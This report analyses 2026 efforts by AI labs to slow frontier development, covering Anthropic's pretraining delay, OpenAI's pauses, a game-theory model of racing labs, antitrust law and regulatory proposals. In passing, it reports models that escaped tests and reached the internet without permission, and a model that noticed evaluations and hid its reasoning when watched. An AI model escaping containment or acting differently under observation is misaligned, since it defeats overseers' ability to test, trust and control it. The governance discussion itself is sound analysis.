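Amodei explained the delay more fully in his second essay, on 30 November. Anthropic had pushed back the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Mathur reported that the company had already fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The plan hadn't changed by 3 December, when Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it doesn't affect the models already on sale.

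New shareholders couldn't easily have stopped the delay. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the firm can elect most of the board. Going public may still make management more sensitive to the share price.

How much Anthropic gave up is hard to judge. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would be giving up half of it. At the pace METR estimated, six weeks of progress equals about twelve weeks at the previous year's pace.

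However, the delay affects only one stage of one model, and Anthropic can use its computers in the meantime to serve customers or refine existing models. That would make the delay far less expensive than leaving them idle. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which it expected in December. At that rate, six idle weeks would waste more than $4 billion on that contract alone.

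The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the passage about the delay, and one reader asked in the comments whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been about to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that a fake pause would sacrifice the company's credibility for very little. Even the Tech Trenches post accepts that something was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic could have started in November.

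Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. It may use the model for safety research during that time. The wait only slightly slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development, because researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model would make their work 10% faster, the wait delays them by a little over one day. If it would make their work 50% faster, the delay is nearly five days. The rule may be more useful as practice for a longer wait. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei doesn't say who will check compliance, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

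Later the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argued that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but that there should be limits on how far AI's intelligence exceeds people's. They announced no new delay, but said that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, NDTV Profit reported. A firm in an assurance game would have the same complaint. OpenAI also promised to publish how well its models predict text, a commercially sensitive measure of its progress, which would let rivals see a little more of what it is doing.

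### Did the two firms slow down together?

The reasons the two firms gave mostly don't fit mutual restraint, in which each slows down because the other has.

| Step | Reason the firm gave | Link to the other firm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Hugging Face break-in | None stated |
| Anthropic pauses some tests and riskier training (by the end of August) | Its own break-ins | None stated |
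| Altman promises to admit evaluators (12 September) | Development should slow | Matched Amodei's pledge the same day |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | A model reached the internet without permission | None stated |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (disclosed 26 October) | A higher standard of security and alignment | None stated, but OpenAI had recently paused |

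The timing of Anthropic's delay is at least consistent with mutual restraint. A reader of StanislavKrym's post observed that safety problems had already delayed OpenAI that autumn by about as long as Anthropic was now delaying. The delay therefore put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than it would have if OpenAI had been moving at full speed. But a firm could time a delay this way without any understanding with its rival. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic was still saying in October that it wouldn't pace the frontier on its own.

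OpenAI's pauses are even easier to explain. A firm whose agents keep escaping from its tests has good reason to stop and fix the problem, even if it has no competitors. That is reassuring about OpenAI, but it makes the restraint fragile, because a firm that pauses after an accident will probably resume once it thinks it has fixed the cause, whether or not its rival is still holding back.

Firms might also influence each other through their reputations. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He names no examples in that passage, but the pledge on evaluators shows that one firm can quickly copy another's good idea. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also races to build more capable models,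 partly to have this influence, and that rivals copy the racing too. Amodei concedes that there is a tension, because a firm that leads has more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

So far OpenAI and Anthropic have openly matched each other on transparency, which requires relatively little sacrifice. There isn't good evidence yet that either has given up months of progress because the other did.

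### Google's releases during the slowdown

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon at the start of October. Shortly before Amodei's second essay, it replaced Argon with Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google reported in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* that the model scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, according to Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ*.

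Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had agreed with Amodei, Altman and Musk in September that development needed to slow. Google's release of four models in seven weeks doesn't look like slowing, and could suggest that Google was exploiting OpenAI's and Anthropic's restraint.

The dates don't support that conclusion, at least for Neon. Building such a model takes months, so Google must have started work on it well before anyone announced a delay in pretraining. Neon's lead is also small. It trails Opus 5.5 on two programming tests, and two larger, slower models scored higher on the index. OpenAI and Anthropic had also released new models, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol has a higher version number than the model it shelved.

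Google could still gain from the delay without changing its plans. Suppose Anthropic's next model would have come out four weeks before Google's next comparable one. If Anthropic delayed its model by six weeks, Google's would come out first by two weeks. How much business Anthropic would lose depends on how easily its customers switch. Google owns shares in Anthropic, so it would also bear part of the loss.

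A third firm can take customers from its rivals without being less careful than they are. Google says Neon has the same protections against severe misuse as its larger model, Carbon, and the company is limiting a version for cybersecurity work to trusted defenders. If those protections are good, Google's progress would mainly hurt Anthropic rather than the public. The public would be in more danger if the firm that moved ahead had weak safeguards, or if Anthropic hurried to catch up.

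American officials worry more about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese wouldn't, and that nothing else would matter if they pulled ahead. Anthropic's delay is only six weeks, while Amodei thinks American firms usually have a lead of six to 12 months, so Bessent's argument is much stronger against an indefinite pause than against this delay. For both Google and China, the effect of the delay should become visible only in 2027, when the postponed model would have been on sale.

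### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics suspected that the two firms' talk of slowing down was a sales pitch as soon as they filed their papers in June. Gary Marcus, a well-known AI sceptic, said it sounded like "pre-IPO marketing", meant to address a public backlash. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former chief AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to bring about regulation that would sideline its competitors. Daily Sabah reports that the French researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments.

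Tech Trenches makes the fullest case, based mainly on dates. Anthropic published its June essay three days after filing for its listing. Amodei published his first essay on pacing ten days before the release of Opus 5.5, and his second 11 days after the shares began trading. The writer admits there is no proof that anyone planned this, but thinks the argument doesn't depend on such proof.

Anthropic releases models so often that publishing an essay near a launch is weak evidence of deliberate timing. If a company launches something every five weeks, an essay published on a random day has a 60% chance of falling within ten days of a launch. The June coincidence with the filing for a first listing is more striking, because a company makes that filing only once. Even so, a firm about to sell shares has reason to set out its view of the risks at that time, whether or not it hopes to profit from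 them.

The way Anthropic disclosed the delay also doesn't fit the theory well. The delay first appeared among the risk factors, probably the least promotional part of a prospectus, as something that could reduce revenue. By the time Amodei drew wide attention to it, the company already had its $81 billion. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but investors had been able to read about the delay for five weeks, and Tech Trenches itself notes that index funds had to buy the stock by the day's close.

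OpenAI's actions are harder to explain as marketing. Stopping work on its best models and shelving a release would be an expensive way to advertise, particularly because both drew attention to models that OpenAI couldn't control. Some sceptics say that the firms also delayed their listings for financial reasons. But neither selling shares nor holding off is strong evidence of a financial motive if critics can cite both as evidence for it.

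Many employees seem to believe the warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and Coxon gave up his job. But a company can time its warnings strategically even if its employees are sincere. How a firm responds to rules that would bind it is probably a better test of its sincerity than what it publishes. OpenAI does badly on this test if Alex Bores, a New York legislator, is right that it tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

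Self-interest probably explains the timing and tone of some of these essays, but it explains the pauses much less well. Anthropic's six-week pause is the hardest to verify, because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can tell when pretraining starts. An evaluator working inside Anthropic could confirm the planned and actual start dates without revealing how the model works.

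## What could slow both firms at once?

Most of the restraint in 2026 was one firm's response to its own accidents. A common rule, which binds every firm in the race at the same time, would restrain both firms regardless of what each expected the other to do. Gan uses an illustrative model of three labs to calculate how much difference such a rule could make.

The model starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs put half of their computing power into making models more capable, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule held their research to the level that would maximise their joint value, they would take 69 months and run a 6% risk. The slower pace is safer because it leaves more time for safety research. Each year of that research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at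 every later level of capability, which outweighs the risk from the extra months of exposure.

Gan separates the prize for arriving first from the hazard externality, which is that each of three equal labs counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the labs would put 0.33% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would be 12%. If they still raced for the prize but each counted all the danger it added, they would put in 3.1%, and the risk would be 33%. Neither force alone makes the labs race very fast, but they strengthen each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger in effect triples the weight of everything it gains by hurrying, including better odds of winning the prize. A policy that weakened either force could therefore do a lot of good.

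### Why one lab's restraint achieves so little

If one lab cuts research to 0.06% of its computing power, the level under the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from a rule that binds all three. Most of that drop comes from the careful lab adding less danger itself, since the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had ignored it.

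A voluntary promise by all three labs to keep to 0.06% wouldn't last either, because each would gain by speeding up again. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) illustrates how little an appeal can do with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

### What full sharing would do

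The race would also disappear in Gan's model if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All the labs would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the prize would no longer reward speed. Each lab's research would make every lab arrive sooner and raise the danger to everyone in the same proportion. A lab deciding how much research to do would therefore weigh the full danger against the full benefit of arriving sooner, just as someone setting a common rule for all the labs would.

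In practice, firms would share less than this. A firm that delayed publication would have a head start until it published, and one that kept some work private would still have a reason to hurry. Foreign rivals would read the findings too. Gan also considers only the danger of losing control of AI, not the chance that someone uses published findings to build a weapon. In the model, labs keep investing even though none can get ahead. Full sharing is more useful for explaining why firms race than as a plan.

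### How far the numbers depend on assumptions

The 18 months is an input that Gan took, along with the 75% risk, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the pull of the prize so that racing labs would choose to spend half of their computing power on research. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on computing power continuing to double every six months, an almost 3,000-fold increase over that period. A lab that puts 0.06% of its computing power into research makes almost no progress at first, and most of its progress comes late, when it has vastly more hardware.

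The finding that a common rule lowers risk is much more robust than the estimate of how much, which depends on the assumed risk at full speed. If that risk is 25%, the rule lowers it to 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points rather than 69. Below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because labs facing so little danger would go faster than the model assumes even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a race at full speed.

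The best rule is also extreme. If the labs could delay the finish by at most 12 months, they would put 7.7% of their computing power into research, and the risk would fall only to 47%.

### Evaluators and the White House Accord

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Felstead quotes, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treated the race as a collective action problem. They argued that firms cooperate more readily if they trust each other, gain more when everyone is careful, lose more when everyone rushes, lose less by being careful alone, or gain less by rushing alone. The current proposals differ mainly in which of these conditions they would change.

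Outside evaluators would mostly affect trust. In the first "We Must Pace the Frontier" essay, Amodei proposed three steps, starting with every frontier company giving a permanent outside team the access an employee has. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the team would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished products. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

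Evaluators don't make racing less profitable, but they can make it harder to hide if they share some of what they find with the rival firm. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, evaluators admitted under a voluntary pledge don't answer to an authority that can give the firm orders.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, has a similar weakness. It has no penalties and no limit on speed. Each company promised controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results, but the companies don't have to publish the audits. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

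In Gan's model, the accord leaves the race at least as fast as before. Even if the audits led every lab to raise its safety share to 25%, the risk would be 54%, partly because labs with less to fear would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. If the audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would drop to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% once the labs sped up.

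Gan's calculation leaves out trust because the labs in the model have no doubts about each other. Two real firms in an assurance game might slow down if a reliable auditor vouched for both. An audit won't have that effect if the rival never sees it, so publishing the results might slow the race more than adding another layer of controls.

### Amodei's five principles for a law

By June 2026 Amodei was arguing that disclosure laws were no longer enough and that the government should regulate AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory technical testing. His second pacing essay, published on 30 November, set out five principles for a federal law, and UA.News describes each of them.

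| What the law would require | What would change for a firm that wanted to race |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments before each training run and before internal use, and public reports of serious incidents | Others would learn sooner what it was building |
| Tests by the government or licensed auditors, with power to ban a release | It could lose the launch it had hurried to make |
| Evaluators inside the company with an employee's access | It would find it harder to race in secret |
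| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help build its successors | Its lead would grow more slowly |
| Adequate safeguards before it trained or released models beyond set levels of capability | It couldn't get past a level just by hurrying |

Only the last two directly limit speed. The waiting period, like Anthropic's 14-day rule, slows a firm more as AI contributes more to research. A 90-day wait would set a firm back by about eight days if the new model made research 10% faster, and by 30 days if it made research 50% faster. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. The wait would limit one way of winning the race, but firms could still compete by spending more on people and chips.

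For the final principle, Amodei considered a cap on the computing power firms use to make models more capable, which is close to Gan's common rule. He preferred to tie progress to safeguards, with an agency setting the levels. A cap is probably easier to check, but a firm under a cap gains nothing by making its models safer sooner. If firms need safeguards before they can build more capable models, some of the race for capability becomes a race to develop safeguards. But somebody has to judge when the safeguards are good enough.

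Mowshowitz supports most of these ideas but doubts that the audits would be effective. He thinks any company that wanted to could game a required risk report, and notes that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its real policy.

Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic held in June that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless it passed something at least as strong as the company's own proposal (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). The November essay met a "chilly reception" outside the company (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). But the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to Parekh, so its prospects may improve.

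### OpenAI's rising limits

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, with an international agency to inspect them.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 replaces the yearly limit with a series of steps. It would limit how much more intelligent than people AI could become, and the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To go beyond each step, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first test would be whether people could still monitor what a model was doing. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* reports OpenAI's argument that, without shared standards, more careful firms would be at a "competitive disadvantage". In terms of the game, the proposal would reduce both what a firm loses by being careful and what its rival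 gains by rushing.

OpenAI wants to base the steps partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A firm might also be able to use later stages of training to make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its perplexity, which may be why OpenAI wants to use other tests as well.

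Both companies would let developers go further only after showing adequate safeguards, but they differ on enforcement. Amodei wants government agencies that can block a model, whereas OpenAI, according to UA.News, does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a firm that broke the rules. If the two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's plan would fail because of that omission.

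### Sharing the prize

Another approach is to make winning less valuable. Under a windfall clause, a firm promises to give away much of any extremely large profits it might make from AI. Researchers usually suggest giving the money to good causes, though a firm could also share it with its rivals.

Gan's figures suggest this could have a large effect. In the main case, the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. If it made up a quarter, with the rest of the model unchanged, the three labs would put 8% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. The winner could achieve this by splitting half of the prize equally among all three labs, itself included, or by giving two-thirds of it to charity.

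Giving the money to charity helps in Gan's model because each lab has a business worth protecting even if it loses the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a firm with maximum enmity has nothing if it loses, so it would take the same risks for a smaller prize. Sharing with the loser would help in both models, but it would look a lot like two competitors pooling profits, which competition authorities dislike.

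The 2021 paper that applies Armstrong and colleagues' model to companies found that firms would often gain by signing a windfall clause. But the winner might not keep the promise. By the time it came due, shareholders would want the company to get out of it, and the company would have more money to spend on doing so than any other in history.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). In Armstrong and colleagues' example, the leader ran a 70% risk of disaster to stay ahead of a close rival. If the rival had stopped competing, the leader could have taken every precaution and still won.

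The promise would have this effect only if the leader believed it. OpenAI would decide for itself whether Anthropic or Google was close enough and shared the right values, and it would do so when it had the most to lose from that decision. A firm that thinks it is the most careful in the race will rarely conclude that its rival deserves to win.

### When slowing down together could be a cartel

Competition law makes it hard for firms to agree to slow down without a government's involvement. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning courts won't consider any justification. The standard examples are agreements to fix prices or limit output. A joint pause resembles an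 output limit in form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and selling products.

Felstead argues that the legal risk depends on how the firms arrange the pause. He considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, others pause work on similar models, and all resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. If each firm decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between the firms carries the most risk. If each firm instead signs separately with the same auditor, who can order the pauses, this is easier to defend but still lets one firm's failed test hold back another firm's product. The features that would make a pause hold, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also the evidence a prosecutor would need.

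Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might see AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But firms' lawyers would have to expect years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, and many would advise against taking part.

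The same problem is more explicit in European law, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit or control "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement was nearly the opposite of a safety pause, because it held back technology that would have reduced harm, but it shows that firms can form a cartel by restricting development alone.

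Both systems have exemptions. The American National Cooperative Research and Production Act puts qualifying joint research and standard-setting under the rule of reason. It would help firms that did safety research together more than firms that agreed to stop doing capability research. The EU permits an agreement that improves production or promotes technical progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and the agreement doesn't eliminate competition. Firms could argue that making a model safer is technical progress. If all the leading developers agreed to pause, they would find it harder to show that the agreement didn't eliminate competition.

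Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. Amodei wrote in his first pacing essay that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". But *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". There is reason for suspicion, because the two leaders have been in a price war, and managers who met to discuss how fast to release models could use the meeting to end it.

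A narrow exemption could lower this risk, for example by allowing firms to discuss safety tests and training dates but not prices, customers or sales. Felstead favours something like this, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion, and notes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors. A statute requiring developers to stop at certain levels of capability would be the cleanest solution, because firms that obey a law aren't conspiring. Competition law is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a private deal between OpenAI and Anthropic than to Amodei's legislation.

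### Would the rules protect the incumbents?

The most common objection is regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks raised it after Amodei's second essay. According to the Korean news site OhmyNews, he said Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the law to cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, although frontier models use about 10²⁷. A start-up that adapted an open model of the smaller size would presumably have to meet every requirement. If Anthropic did seek that threshold, it was asking for one 100 times lower than needed to cover frontier models.

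Compliance can also hurt small firms more, even if every firm follows the same rule. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual sales at its latest quarterly rate, but half the budget of a start-up that spends $100 million a year.

According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, while the public is debating AI rules openly and is wary of the industry. This doesn't answer a dispute about what lobbyists wrote in a draft bill very well, and changing the draft would be a better response. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the rules to the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, rather than to every model above some size. A start-up that adapted an open model would then be exempt.

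A limit on capability also restrains the leaders first, since a firm that is a year behind can keep going until it reaches the same level. It would therefore be a poor way to protect the leaders' position. The capture objection is strong against low thresholds and expensive paperwork, but much weaker against a limit that would affect only the most advanced firms.

### Developers outside the rule

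A law in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue, and it can't slow a model that people have already downloaded. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* described the same proposal as an attempt to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly.

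Amodei's answer is to use and extend American firms' lead. He wants tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. If foreign firms depend heavily on copying the leaders, slowing the leaders would slow the foreign firms too, but nobody outside those firms knows how much they depend on it.

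Amodei estimates the American lead at six to 12 months, which limits what a domestic rule could do. Without China's cooperation, American firms would use up even a 12-month lead before they got half the benefit of Gan's common rule. That partial benefit would still be a large reduction in risk, so the objection is much stronger against waiting several years than against waiting a few months.

### Could regulators make things worse?

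Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). He objects that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. If they are right, drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do more harm than good.

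Even a competent regulator would have trouble measuring the danger. OpenAI's June proposal for federal regulation described how federal law would override state law in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the system would need. Most of these don't exist yet, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The tests that do exist are becoming less reliable. OpenAI's Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI went ahead with the release even though the testers had reported that they were unable to judge the model's safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026).

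A law that requires proof of safety could become an indefinite ban if nobody can show that a powerful model is safe, and it does nothing if the regulator accepts weak proof. Waiting for better science is also risky because it could take decades, as Karnofsky (2024) points out in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He suggests treating early safety rules like early versions of a product, which companies can try out and revise as they find faults. That works well for mistakes people can notice and fix, but less well for a threshold that is too lenient, because the first sign of trouble could be a disaster. A waiting period is less vulnerable to these errors because officials only have to check that enough time has passed, although someone must still decide which models are powerful enough to trigger it.

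### The cost of waiting

Delay would also postpone any benefits of the next models, including new medicines. 80,000 Hours argues that the loss may be smaller than people imagine, because existing models would stay on sale and businesses have barely begun to use them. In Gan's model, a common rule shifts computing power from research to serving customers, but Gan doesn't count customers' gains or losses when working out the best speed.

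At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of delay is worthwhile for the three labs together if it reduces the risk by about three percentage points, at least when the risk is small. A patient who might die before the next generation of models arrives would want a larger reduction, while someone who also counted future generations would accept a smaller one. So people who agree about the danger can still disagree about how fast to go.

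Others object that pacing is far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that firms can build AI safely. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. The answer would show how much of his opposition comes from fear of rivals and how much from confidence that his own company can make AI safe.
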